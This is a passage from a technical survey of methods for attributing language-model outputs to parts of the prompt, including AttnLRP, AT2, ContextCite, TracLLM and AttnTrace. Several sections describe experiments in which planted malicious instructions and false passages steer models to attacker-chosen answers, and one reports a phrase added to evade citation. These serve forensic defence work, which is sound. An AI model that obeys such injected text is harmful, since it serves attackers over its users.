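The rankings still usually beat random orders in the deletion and insertion tests, and the size of the residual correlated only weakly with how well a ranking did (−0.26 for deletion and −0.22 for insertion). For these models, an analyst can reasonably use the scores to decide which tokens to examine first, but not to report that a sentence accounts for, say, 30% of the answer's score.

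### Relevance propagation through an attention layer

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the target token's logit and passes it backward through the model. Each layer divides the amount it receives among its inputs. As *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains, the total should stay the same in every layer, a principle called conservation. In a linear layer with inputs $x_i$, weights $W_{ji}$ and outputs $z_j$, the relevance $R$ of an input is

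$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{W_{ji}\, x_i}{z_j + \varepsilon}\, R_j,$$

so each input receives credit in proportion to what it added to the output. The tiny number $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. An activation function with one input and one output passes its relevance on unchanged.

Attention is harder to handle because it multiplies quantities that all depend on the prompt. An attention head computes a query from the token at the current position, and a key and a value from each token it can read. The product of the query with a key gives a matching score. A function called softmax turns the matching scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the head's output is the weighted sum of the values. Here is an invented head that reads only two tokens and whose values are single numbers:

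| Token | Matching score | Attention weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin | 1.39 | 0.8 | 3 | 2.4 |
| Paris | 0 | 0.2 | −2 | −0.4 |

The output is 2.0. Suppose the layers above have assigned it a relevance of 1. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, give rules for passing this relevance back:

1. Divide the relevance in proportion to the products in the last column. "Berlin" gets $2.4 / 2 = 1.2$ and "Paris" gets $-0.4 / 2 = -0.2$.
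2. Split each share equally between the attention weight and the value. Berlin's value and weight get 0.6 each, and Paris's get −0.1 each.
3. Pass the weights' relevance through the softmax. A matching score $s_i$ with weight $A_i$ receives $s_i \big(R_{A_i} - A_i \sum_j R_{A_j}\big)$. For "Berlin" this is $1.39 \times (0.6 - 0.8 \times 0.5) = 0.28$, and for "Paris" it is 0. The remaining 0.22 goes to a constant term, since a softmax produces positive weights even when all its inputs are zero.
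4. Split Berlin's 0.28 equally between its key and the query, which get 0.14 each.
5. Use the linear rule to carry the relevance of the values, keys and query back to the tokens that produced them.

"Berlin" receives 0.74, "Paris" −0.10 and the token at the current position 0.14, while 0.22 stays with the constant term. Real values have many components, and the same arithmetic applies to each. Normalization layers, which rescale the numbers between blocks, pass relevance through unchanged. Repeating the procedure down to the embeddings takes about as much computation as one ordinary backward pass.

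Achtibat and colleagues tested the scores by deleting tokens in both orders, most relevant first and least relevant first, and measuring the area between the two curves. A larger area is better. For next-word prediction on Wikipedia with Llama 2-7B, AttnLRP reached 10.93, a method that multiplies attention by gradients 9.79, Integrated Gradients 4.05 and input times gradient 0.18. On Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model, the token AttnLRP scored highest was in the marked answer for 96% of questions, compared with 50% for an earlier version of relevance propagation. This test assumes that the model relied on that part of the prompt. Changes in which experts the router selects don't disturb AttnLRP, because it is computed only at the real prompt and not along a path from a reference input.

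Its scores depend on how the model performs a calculation. Sundararajan and colleagues built two small networks with identical outputs for all inputs and showed that an earlier form of relevance propagation scored their inputs differently. *Revisiting LRP* finds that existing rules for transformers, the architecture of today's language models, break conservation because they ignore the encoding of each token's position. Even perfect conservation would not guarantee agreement with ablation, and *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) examines cases where the two disagree.

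### Why attention weights are not contributions

Attention weights, which the model has already computed, can misassign credit when used alone because they leave out the values they multiply. In the table above, they would give "Paris" a fifth of the credit, although it lowers the output. A token with a weight of 0.9 and a value of zero would get most of the credit while adding nothing. Real models often attend heavily to full stops or to the marker that begins the text.

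Attention weights are also not specific to a particular answer. At a given position, they are the same whether we ask about "Berlin" or "Paris" as the next token. They also leave out the feed-forward blocks between attention layers. Achtibat and colleagues note that researchers have found much of a model's factual knowledge in these blocks.

Huang and Chan's Grad-ELLM restores some of the missing information. It multiplies each token's value by an attention-like weight and by the gradient of the target logit with respect to the attention output. It then sets negative results to zero, so "Paris" would score zero here, which would hide that it counted against the answer.

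HETA, which Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, propose, combines more ingredients:

$$\text{score}_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i).$$

$M_i$ measures how much attention flows from token $i$ to the target position, accounting for the size of the values. $S_i$ estimates curvature, or how fast the gradient changes. $I_i$ is the change in the predicted distribution when the token is masked, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are weights that the analyst sets. The curvature term is meant to detect influence where the gradient vanishes, but it wouldn't help in the example from Sundararajan and colleagues, because a flat line has no curvature either. The masking term would help, but it requires an extra pass for each token.

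Pramanik and colleagues report that HETA beats nine other methods by wide margins, but these results are hard to rely on. One of their measures is the share of credit on the relevant passage minus the share on an irrelevant one. HETA's scores are never negative and sum to 1, so this difference can't exceed 1, but the reported values run from 4.25 to 5.10. Their other main tests, Soft-NC and Soft-NS, keep words at random, with probabilities that depend on the scores. Huang and Chan show that a method can do better on such tests merely because its average score is higher.

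### Estimating ablation effects from attention

Some attention heads' weights are more useful for attribution than others'. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) asked the small model Phi-3.5-mini about a kicker's shortest field goal in an American football game. One head attended strongly to the three distances that appeared in the answer, while two others attended to seemingly unrelated words. Averaging attention weights over all heads therefore mixes useful weights with less useful ones.

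Their method, AT2, learns how far to rely on each head. The score of source $i$ is

$$\text{score}_i = \sum_{\ell, h} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_{\ell h}(i),$$

where $a_{\ell h}(i)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ pays to the source while the model writes the target span, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ is the head's coefficient. To find the coefficients, they took 2,000 examples and ablated a random half or so of the tokens 32 times in each. They then chose coefficients for which the summed scores of the remaining tokens best tracked the measured probability of the answer. This takes about 64,000 forward passes, but only once per model. Scoring a new answer then takes less time than a single forward pass.

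AT2 outperformed both averaged attention and the gradient norm on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, as measured by top-5 log-probability drop and LDS. It did about as well as a method that performs many new ablations for every answer. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked nearly as well as those learned from the task at hand, and coefficients learned on single tokens also worked for sentences. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea to images, using each head's attention to predict the effect of ablating a region.

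Giving a head a fixed coefficient assumes that it is about equally informative in every prompt. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) found cases where this seems to fail in *AttnTrace*. For each question, they planted five false passages among the retrieved ones to make Llama-3.1-8B answer incorrectly, then counted how many of each method's top five passages were planted. On Natural Questions, AT2 found 66% of the planted passages and plain averaged attention found 87%.

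Wang and colleagues also describe a problem that affects all attention scores. The weights of a head sum to 1, so when several passages support the same answer, they split the attention and each looks less important than it would alone. Their method, AttnTrace, draws a random 40% of the passages 30 times, so that fewer passages supporting the same answer appear together. For each draw, it runs the original answer through the model and scores a passage by the average attention to its five most-attended tokens. It then averages the scores over the draws. Using only five tokens keeps the many uninformative words in a passage from diluting its score.

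| Method | False passages found, Natural Questions | False passages found, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 11% | 33% |
| AT2 | 66% | 66% |
| Averaged attention | 87% | 75% |
| AttnTrace | 96% | 95% |

These figures measure how well each method detects the planted passages, not how accurately it predicts the effects of ablation. AT2 learns from ablations, whereas AttnTrace does not use them. The five planted passages are redundant, so a method that correctly predicted a small effect from removing one of them would do badly in this test.

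In an experiment closer to an ablation test, Wang and colleagues inserted a malicious instruction three times into long documents, and the model gave the attacker's answer in 77% of cases. After they removed the five passages with the highest AttnTrace scores, the rate fell to 1%. They also used Llama-3.1-8B to trace answers written by GPT-5, whose attention weights are not available. Removing the passages it identified cut the attack's success rate on GPT-5 from 60% to zero. A direct instruction to give a particular answer probably affects many models similarly, so using an open model as a substitute is more likely to work here than with an ordinary answer.

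## Perturbation methods for parts of the prompt

Perturbation methods remove parts of the prompt and score the original answer again, so they don't need gradients or attention weights. A prompt with $n$ sources has $2^n$ subsets that we could keep, or about a million for 20 sentences, so each method tests only some of them. The choice of subsets affects what the method's scores mean.

### Leave-one-out, Shapley values and LIME

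Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ sources and $v(S)$ the target score when the prompt contains only the question and the sources in $S$. Leave-one-out computes $v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$ for each source $i$, which takes $n + 1$ passes through the model. We can also score the answer with one source alone, $v(\{i\})$, which Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) call single text contribution in *TracLLM*. This takes $n$ passes, and each takes little compute because the prompt is short.

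For a Shapley value, we start with no sources, add them one at a time in some order, and record how much the score rises when source $i$ arrives. The average of these rises over all $n!$ orders is the Shapley value of $i$. Grouping the orders by the set $R$ of sources that come before $i$ gives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{R \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|R|!\,(n - |R| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(R \cup \{i\}) - v(R)\big].$$

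The exact value requires evaluating all $2^n$ subsets, so in practice we average over a few random orders. Twenty orders of 200 passages take about 4,000 forward passes. The increases within each order add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, so the estimates satisfy completeness even with a single order, though the individual scores may then be far from the exact values.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced for classifiers in 2016, removes random sets of sources and fits a weighted sum to the resulting scores. It counts subsets close to the full prompt more heavily, and the fitted weights are the attributions. A year later, Lundberg and Lee found a way to get Shapley values from the same kind of fit. Their method, Kernel SHAP, weights a subset of $s$ sources by

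$$\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\, s\,(n-s)},$$

so nearly full and nearly empty subsets count most. With four sources, a subset of one or three has a weight of 0.25 and a subset of two has 0.125.

### Two passages that each suffice

Wang and colleagues give an example in which someone asks when the second season of *Andor* comes out. One passage in the prompt gives the date, April 22, 2025, and another is a planted instruction to output that date. Either passage is enough to make the model give the date. If the score is 1 when the model gives the date and 0 otherwise, then $v(\varnothing) = 0$ and the other three subsets score 1.

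Removing either passage alone leaves the score unchanged, so both leave-one-out effects are 0. The Shapley value averages a passage's contribution over the two orders in which the passages can be added. In each order, the first passage raises the score by 1 and the second adds nothing, so each passage has a Shapley value of one half.

Both pairs of numbers are correct, but they are useful for different things. From the zeros, we can correctly predict that the model will still give the date if we delete one passage. They don't help us find the planted instruction, because every irrelevant passage also scores 0. The halves do distinguish the two passages that matter, and since they add up to the whole effect, they are a reasonable way to divide credit or payment. But someone who read them as a forecast would wrongly expect deleting one passage to remove half the effect.

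Shapley values have a blind spot of their own. Suppose the question is whether Alice or Charlie is taller, and the prompt contains "Alice is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Charlie". Now the model needs both sentences, and the Shapley values are again one half each:

| Score for each of the two sources | Either one suffices | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
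| One source alone | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Shapley value | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |

Computing both leave-one-out and single-source scores distinguishes the two situations and takes about $2n$ passes. With larger groups, such as three passages where any two suffice, both scores are zero, and only a method that tests other combinations will detect the passages' effect.

### ContextCite

ContextCite, the 2024 method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, adapts LIME to generated text. It works as follows:

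1. Split the context into $n$ sentences.
2. Draw 32 random subsets, keeping each sentence with probability one half.
3. For each subset, compute the probability $p$ of the original statement and convert it to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.
4. Fit a weighted sum of the sentences to these 32 numbers, with a penalty (LASSO) that sets most weights to exactly zero.
5. Use the remaining weights as the scores.

The third step converts the probability because a weighted sum can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, where probabilities must lie. For a long statement, whose probability is tiny, the converted value is almost the same as the log-probability.

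In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 32 ablations to estimate 98 weights, one for each sentence of a text about Antarctica. Fitting that many weights would ordinarily take at least 98 measurements, but fewer are enough here because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. If $k$ of $n$ sources matter and their effects roughly add up, the number of random ablations needed is in theory on the order of $k \log n$. Doubling the number of sentences a statement draws on therefore roughly doubles the number of ablations, while doubling the document's length adds only slightly to it.

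In the main experiment, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini answered questions about Wikipedia articles (averaging 166 sentences), answered questions that draw on several documents (42 sentences), and summarized news stories (32 sentences), with up to 1,000 examples of each task. On both top-$k$ drop and LDS, ContextCite with 32 ablations matched or beat leave-one-out, averaged attention, gradient norms and text similarity throughout, and more ablations improved it further. Averaged attention came close on Llama but did poorly on Phi. ContextCite also did better than Kernel SHAP, especially with few ablations. Its LDS was lower when the sources were single words instead of sentences, perhaps because a statement depends on more words than sentences and the words' effects depend more on one another.

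Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that the method takes 32 times as much compute as generating the answer, although the passes can run in parallel. Attributing a second statement from the same answer takes almost no extra compute, because the same passes already give the probabilities of that statement's tokens.

ContextCite was also tested on planted instructions. On Phi-3-mini, it ranked the planted text first for 90% of 20 handwritten attacks and 85% of 22 machine-optimized ones. On Llama-3-8B, it did so for 90 of 91 machine-optimized attacks of another kind. The combined rate is about 95%, but two thirds of the cases come from the Llama-3-8B set. One of the misses was arguably a correct attribution. Phi-3-mini had refused to summarize an article about Tupper Lake, New York, and ContextCite ranked a sentence about a war protester who set himself on fire above the attack string. The model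 still refused when the attack string was removed.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspect that ContextCite fails when many sources contain the same information, and a simple calculation supports this. Suppose any one of five passages is enough to produce the output. Removing a passage then matters only if the other four are already missing, which happens in 1 of 16 random subsets on average. A plain linear fit to the 0-or-1 scores therefore gives each passage an average weight of 1/16, compared with a Shapley value of 1/5, and the penalty may push such small weights to zero. A user can detect a poor fit by leaving a few ablations out of it and checking whether the weights predict their results.

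AT2 has largely replaced ContextCite for anyone with access to attention weights, because it needs no new ablations for each answer. ContextCite is still the simpler choice for attributing only a handful of answers, since AT2's initial training isn't worthwhile for so few.

### MExGen

ContextCite needs the probability of the original answer, which many commercial models no longer provide. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) presents MExGen, a method designed to work with or without that probability. If only text is available, MExGen generates a new answer for each shortened prompt and measures how similar it is to the original answer. Ways to measure similarity include comparing embeddings of the two answers, using a separate model to test whether one implies the other, and computing BERTScore, which matches the words of the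 two answers by their meaning in context.

The version published in 2025 gives an example with a short text about Beyoncé and the answer "She was born and raised in Houston". When one part of the text is removed, the model answers that she was born in Houston, and the similarity to the original answer falls from 1.0 to 0.4. When the whole sentence about Houston is removed, the model answers that the information is not in the context, and the similarity is 0.01. The shorter answer still names the right city, so the drop to 0.4 shows how sensitive such scores are to wording. If the model samples its answers at random, each prompt needs several runs.

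To limit the number of runs, MExGen first scores sentences or paragraphs, then splits only the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words and scores again with the rest left whole. It uses the sentence's grammatical structure to find phrases, so it doesn't split a name. Users can exclude punctuation, the question or the fixed parts of a prompt template.

MExGen can compute the scores by leave-one-out or by C-LIME or L-SHAP, which are variants of LIME and SHAP that need less computation. C-LIME uses only 5 or 10 random ablations per unit, where LIME by default uses thousands in total, and removes only a few units at a time. L-SHAP estimates a Shapley value from subsets of a unit's neighbors. Because both methods limit which units they remove together, they share some of leave-one-out's weakness. If two sentences at opposite ends of a document are each enough to produce the output, L-SHAP never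 removes them together and gives both a score of zero. C-LIME has the same problem if a fact has more copies than it can remove at once.

In the 2024 version, Monteiro Paes and colleagues removed the highest-scoring tokens, up to 20% of the text, and measured the area under the curve of the resulting change, where a larger area is better. XSUM and CNN/Daily Mail are sets of news articles to summarize, and SQuAD is a set of questions about short passages. PartitionSHAP is the SHAP software's standard method for text.

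| Data | Model | PartitionSHAP | Leave-one-out | L-SHAP | C-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM | DistilBart | 10.7 | 14.1 | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| XSUM | Flan-UL2 | 20.0 | 18.4 | 21.2 | 21.3 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | DistilBart | 9.7 | 13.2 | 14.7 | 13.5 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Flan-UL2 | 30.7 | 28.3 | 30.8 | 31.7 |
| SQuAD | Flan-T5-Large | 59.4 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 61.2 |

The rows are not comparable because the Flan-UL2 rows use a text-based score and the others use log-probabilities. C-LIME beat PartitionSHAP in every row, but the margin was small except on DistilBart. All three models are old and small by today's standards, and the largest has 20 billion weights. The 2025 version adds a comparison with models' own explanations of which parts of the context mattered. Monteiro Paes and colleagues report that MExGen was more faithful than even the explanations from DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model.

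They also surveyed 88 people who worked with language models at a large technology company. Each participant saw news articles, with colors marking the score of each part, alongside summaries by DistilBart, and made seven comparisons between pairs of explanations. Significantly more of them thought that BERTScore explained the summary better than log-probabilities did, and that C-LIME explained it better than L-SHAP. The participants had no clear preference between scores for sentences and scores for a mixture of sentences and phrases.

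Monteiro Paes and colleagues infer that using only the model's text may sometimes work as well as using log-probabilities. The study supports this only weakly, because participants judged how convincing the colors looked and could not see how the model responded when parts of the article were removed. In the removal tests, log-probabilities were the most reliable across different ways of measuring the change, and the researchers recommend using them when they are available. Among the text-only alternatives, BERTScore came closest to reproducing the results obtained with log-probabilities.

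### AttriBoT

Even leave-one-out takes a lot of compute for a model with 70 billion weights. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) reduces the compute needed with several techniques that can be combined.

The first avoids repeated computation. A language model processes text from left to right, so removing the 60th sentence doesn't change the computation for the first 59. AttriBoT stores the attention keys and values from the full prompt and recomputes only what follows the removed sentence. This saves half the computation on average. In practice, it made leave-one-out 1.6 times faster and changed the scores only through rounding.

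The second technique is a hierarchical search. With ten paragraphs, AttriBoT might remove each in turn, keep the two with the largest effects, and then remove single sentences from a prompt that contains only those two. This assumes that a paragraph's effect is close to the sum of its sentences' effects. On HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers draw on several documents, the correlation between a paragraph's effect and that sum was 0.97 for Llama 3.1 70B. The assumption fails when a paragraph states a fact twice, because removing either sentence leaves the other in place and so neither seems to matter. The search still keeps such a paragraph, but if two different paragraphs state the same fact, it may discard both.

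AttriBoT can also use a smaller model from the same family as a proxy. The large model writes the answer, and the small one scores that answer with each sentence removed from the prompt in turn. On HotpotQA, the scores of an 8-billion-weight Llama had a correlation of 0.94 with those of the 70-billion-weight one, and even a 1-billion-weight model reached 0.88. These correlations correspond to 88% and 77% of the variation explained, far more than the 45% that Chlenski and colleagues found for sentences in a typical pair of models. Much of the difference is probably because AttriBoT's models belong to one family and score the same answer. The proxy can also filter the sources, so that the large model scores only those that remain. When the 8-billion-weight model kept its top ten sentences, these included 85% of the ones that stood out in the large model's scores.

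Liu and colleagues tested combinations of these techniques with Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B on three question-answering sets, one of which uses whole research papers as contexts. They computed the true leave-one-out effects, used a statistical test to pick out the unusually large ones, and measured how highly each method ranked those sources. The fastest combinations were more than 300 times faster than plain leave-one-out and still more accurate than attention weights, gradient norms or text similarity. They attribute an answer in about a thirtieth of the time the model took to generate it.

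AttriBoT also matched ContextCite's accuracy with a small fraction of the computation, but the comparison favors AttriBoT because accuracy here means agreement with leave-one-out, which ContextCite does not try to reproduce. On the *Andor* question, a method would have to give both passages a score of zero to agree perfectly with leave-one-out.

### TracLLM

Someone investigating an attack needs to find every planted passage, and attackers often plant several copies. Wang and colleagues designed TracLLM for this case. It looks for the $K$ passages that contributed most to an answer by searching groups of passages:

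1. Split the context into halves, quarters and so on until there are more than $K$ groups.
2. Score each group as if it were a single source.
3. Keep the $K$ highest-scoring groups and discard the rest.
4. Split the remaining groups in half and repeat until each contains one passage.

With 200 passages and $K = 5$, TracLLM starts with eight groups of 25 and finishes after six rounds, scoring at most ten groups in each. With 20 random orders, computing the Shapley values for these groups takes about 1,200 passes, compared with 4,000 for all the passages separately. The later passes are also shorter because the discarded passages are no longer in the prompt.

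For each group, TracLLM averages only the largest 20% of the rises in score. Otherwise, a passage that helps only alongside others, like one of the sentences about Alice and Charlie, would have its score lowered by all the orders in which it was added before them. TracLLM also runs the search with single-source scores and with leave-one-out, and gives each passage the highest of its three scores. The highest score is 1 in both columns of the table above, so the combination finds redundant passages as well as ones that work only together. However, the scores no longer add up to the total effect, so they can't be read as shares of it.

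Wang and colleagues prove that the search finds all the responsible passages if the answer appears exactly when all of them are present, or exactly when at least one is. Real attacks won't always fit one of these two conditions, but many come close. The proof also assumes that $K$ is at least the number of responsible passages and that the search uses ordinary Shapley values.

For the main experiment, they took 100 long documents from each of three datasets and planted an instruction to give a particular wrong answer at five random places in each. The documents averaged 11,000 to 18,000 words, which they cut into passages of 100 words. Llama-3.1-8B read the documents, and each method named the five passages it considered most responsible. These are the results for MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several steps:

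| Method | Share of named passages that were planted | Share of planted passages found | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 6% | 4% | 9 |
| The model's own citations | 22% | 17% | 2 |
| Leave-one-out | 17% | 13% | 192 |
| Shapley, 5 orders | 68% | 55% | 456 |
| ContextCite, 500 ablations | 72% | 60% | 411 |
| One source alone | 94% | 77% | 4 |
| TracLLM | 94% | 77% | 404 |

No method could find all the planted passages, because an instruction that crossed a passage boundary counted as two passages and each method could return only five. Leave-one-out did badly for the reason shown in the *Andor* example. Shapley values with 20 orders matched TracLLM (95% and 78%) but took 1,876 seconds.

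Scoring each passage alone did just as well as TracLLM in a hundredth of the time. Any one copy of the instruction was enough to produce the wrong answer, and single-source scores work best in that case. When there was only one copy, single-source scores found it in 84% of cases and TracLLM in 93%, averaged over the three datasets. In another test, the attack needed two passages. One stated that Bob's favorite phrase was "No idea." and the other told the model to output Bob's favorite phrase. TracLLM found 95% of these passages and single-source scores found 14%. The model was GPT-4o-mini, for which Wang and colleagues compared the wording of answers instead of using probabilities. An investigator can sensibly start with single-source scores and turn to TracLLM if the highest-scoring passages do not reproduce the answer.

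Removing the five passages that TracLLM ranked highest also stopped most of the attacks. With three planted instructions, the attack success rate fell from 77% to 3% on MuSiQue and from 96% to 2% on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about long stories. Asking a stronger model, GPT-4o, for citations was less reliable. It identified 88% of planted false passages on one set of questions, but only 50% after Wang and colleagues added "Do not cite this passage." to those passages.

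TracLLM found 89% of planted false passages on Natural Questions and 80% on HotpotQA. AttnTrace, a later method by some of the same researchers, has done better on this task, but it needs attention weights, while TracLLM can run on text alone.

### Interactions between sources

All these methods give each source a single number, which can't express that two sources are interchangeable or that they work only together. An interaction score can. For two sources it is

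$$v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\varnothing),$$

which is the effect of both together minus the sum of their separate effects. In the *Andor* example it is $1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$, a sign of redundancy. In the example about height it is $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = +1$, so the sentences need each other.

The number of possible interactions grows quickly with the number of sources. A thousand sources form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. Older methods that test combinations one by one become impractical beyond about 20 sources, but SPEX, which Kang, Butler and colleagues introduced in 2025, can handle about a thousand. It writes the target score as a sum of terms, one for every combination of sources, and assumes that only a few terms are large. It then ablates sources in patterns designed so that each measurement mixes many terms in a known way, and finds the large terms with a decoding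 algorithm of the kind that locates errors in a noisy radio signal. On long prompts, SPEX predicted the outputs of language models under ablation up to 20% more faithfully than methods that score sources separately.

SPEX needs tens of thousands of passes for one explanation, which is too many for a large model. Its successor from the same group, ProxySPEX (2025), needs about a tenth as many. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues noticed that when three sources interact, some of the pairs among them usually interact too. Decision trees are good at finding such nested patterns. ProxySPEX therefore ablates random sets of sources and trains a series of small trees to predict the score based on which sources are present, with each tree correcting the errors of the earlier ones. A branch that checks for one source and then another can represent an interaction between them. ProxySPEX extracts the interactions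 from the finished trees without further passes through the language model, and can also compute approximate Shapley values from them.

Even so, thousands of passes are hard to justify for a routine explanation. It takes less computation to find a few important passages with one of the other methods and then test every combination of them. Five passages have only 32 subsets, as many as ContextCite uses, and testing them all gives the exact size of every interaction among the five when the rest of the prompt is held fixed.

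### Averaging over a token instead of deleting it

When the sources are single tokens, deletion often leaves ungrammatical text, and the score then reflects the damage to the sentence as well as the missing information. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, propose to keep the token's place but treat its value as unknown. They replace it with every token in the vocabulary in turn and average the probability of the original answer, giving more weight to replacements that fit the rest of the prompt. If $p$ is the prompt, $r$ the answer and $p^{(t)}$ the prompt with token $t$ in position $i$, the score is

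$$A_i = \log \frac{\Pr(r \mid p)}{\sum_t B(t)\, \Pr(r \mid p^{(t)})}.$$

Here $B(t)$ is the probability of $t$ given all the other tokens in the prompt. A language model predicts only from left to right, so it doesn't provide this number directly. Bayes' rule gives it as

$$B(t) \propto \Pr(t \mid \text{tokens before}) \times \Pr(\text{tokens after} \mid \text{tokens before}, t).$$

Suppose the model answers the prompt "The office moved to Berlin in May. Where is the office?" with "Berlin" with probability 0.8. Suppose also that it assigns "Berlin" a probability of 0.1 at its position in the prompt, and that the answer's probability averages 0.001 when another token takes that position. The denominator is $0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.001 = 0.081$, and the score is $\log(0.8 / 0.081) = 2.29$.

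The denominator always includes the real token $p_i$, so $A_i$ can't exceed $-\log B(p_i)$, which is 2.30 in the example. A token that is easy to predict from the rest of the prompt therefore gets a low score, however much the answer depends on it. If a second sentence also placed the office in Berlin, the model could predict the missing word, and both mentions would score near zero. The method avoids broken sentences, but it has the same problem with redundancy as leave-one-out.

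A negative score means the answer would be more likely with a typical replacement than with the real token. In one prompt, Llama-3.2-1B split the label "Passage" into "Pass" and "age", and "age" had a negative score. The model favored "entence" in its place, as in "Sentence". When Shilpika and colleagues changed the label to "Sentence", a garbled answer about the launch of the Cassini space probe became clear. The nonsense word "Passentence" worked equally well.

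Shilpika and colleagues computed scores for seven short prompts and eight models, none with more than two billion weights, and compared the method with LIME, gradient methods and two other perturbation methods on six of the models. It was usually the best or close to the best on four tests of faithfulness, but seven prompts are too few to establish a ranking. The larger obstacle is the amount of computation. For Llama 3.2, the method scores the answer about 128,000 times at each position in the prompt, once for every token in the vocabulary. Shilpika and colleagues suggest limiting the sum to the most probable replacements, which would require far less computation, but they have not yet tested how much this changes the scores.

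## Attributing long answers and reasoning traces

Many models write thousands of tokens of intermediate reasoning, known as a reasoning trace, before they answer. Long outputs take a lot of compute to attribute because many methods score the sources for one output token at a time. For an output of $M$ tokens in a text of $N$ tokens, the work grows with $M \times N$. Pan, Liu and colleagues report in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (2026) that Integrated Gradients can take over 10 hours to explain 5,000 generated tokens. The direct effect of the prompt on a whole answer can be computed without scoring each output token separately, because the answer's log-probability is a single number with a single gradient. But tracing how the prompt led to one reasoning step, and that step to the next, requires scores for every step.

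The reasoning also receives credit that belongs to the prompt. Pan and colleagues had Qwen3-8B answer questions that required several facts scattered through a long text, then attributed its correct answers with AttnLRP. The reasoning tokens received about 80% of the credit, and over 90% when the reasoning was longer. With extended reasoning, the share of relevant prompt tokens that ranked in the top 10% fell from 26% to under 10%. This ranking left out the model's own tokens, so the reasoning also made the order of the prompt tokens less accurate.

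### Multiplying influence along paths

Suppose a prompt contains three facts about an office and asks how many monitors the office needs. The model writes two reasoning steps and answers "60". The middle columns of this table contain invented weights for how much each row contributed directly to each part of the output.

| Source | To first step | To second step | To answer | To answer, all paths |
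|---|---|---|---|---|
| The office has forty staff. | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Ten of them will leave in June. | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Everyone else needs two monitors. | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.52 |
| First step: 40 − 10 = 30 | – | 0.6 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Second step: 30 × 2 = 60 | – | – | 0.8 | 0.80 |

If we look only at direct contributions to the answer, the second step gets 80% of the credit and the first two facts get none, although the answer would be wrong without them. To account for their influence, we multiply the weights along each path from a fact to the answer and add up the paths, which divides all the credit among the three facts. The sentence about forty staff has one path, through both steps, worth $0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.24$. The sentence about monitors has a direct path worth 0.2 and another through the second step worth $0.4 \times 0.8 = 0.32$, for a total of 0.52.

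Walker and Ewetz build such graphs automatically with a method called CAGE. For each generated sentence, CAGE uses an existing attribution method to score everything before it, including the model's own sentences. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1. If $A$ is the matrix of these weights, the total influence over all paths is

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}.$$

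$A$ contains the direct links, $A^2$ the paths with two links, and so on. The sum is finite because every link runs from earlier text to later text. When the target span has several sentences, CAGE adds their rows of $Y$.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five underlying methods on small Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. It beat the sum of direct scores in all 80 deletion tests in their main results, improving the average score by 11% on questions about several facts and lists of facts, and by 16% on math problems. In another test, they added irrelevant sentences to math problems and counted how many of the relevant sentences received roughly equal shares of the credit. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons. This measure assumes that all the relevant sentences matter about equally, which may not be true of the model.

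The rescaling makes some of CAGE's scores hard to interpret. Because the weights into every step sum to 1, a step that the model would have written almost regardless of the prompt passes on as much credit as one that depended heavily on it. Setting negative scores to zero also hides sources that made a step less likely. Walker and Ewetz found that the scores were much less faithful without these two operations, and explain that negative values can cancel or grow unstable as they pass through the graph. They describe the graph as an abstraction, not a model of the internal computation.

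### FlashTrace

Pan and colleagues' method, FlashTrace, scores a whole span at once. It belongs to a family of methods that measure how much of a token's internal representation came from each source. If $y$ is the representation at the target position and $z$ is the part contributed by one source, the score is

$$\max\big(0,\; \lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert y - z \rVert_1\big),$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values. This measures how much smaller the representation would be without that part.

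FlashTrace replaces $y$ and $z$ with their sums over the target span. An attention head's contribution from source $j$ to position $i$ is an attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ times a vector $v_j$. Because $v_j$ is the same for every target position, the contributions sum to $v_j \sum_i \alpha_{ij}$. FlashTrace adds up the weights, which are single numbers, and does the slow calculation with $v_j$ only once per source. For a span of 5,000 tokens, it finished in under 20 seconds, while Information Flow Routes, the fastest earlier method in the comparison, took over 38 minutes. Pan and colleagues report a speed-up of more than 130 times.

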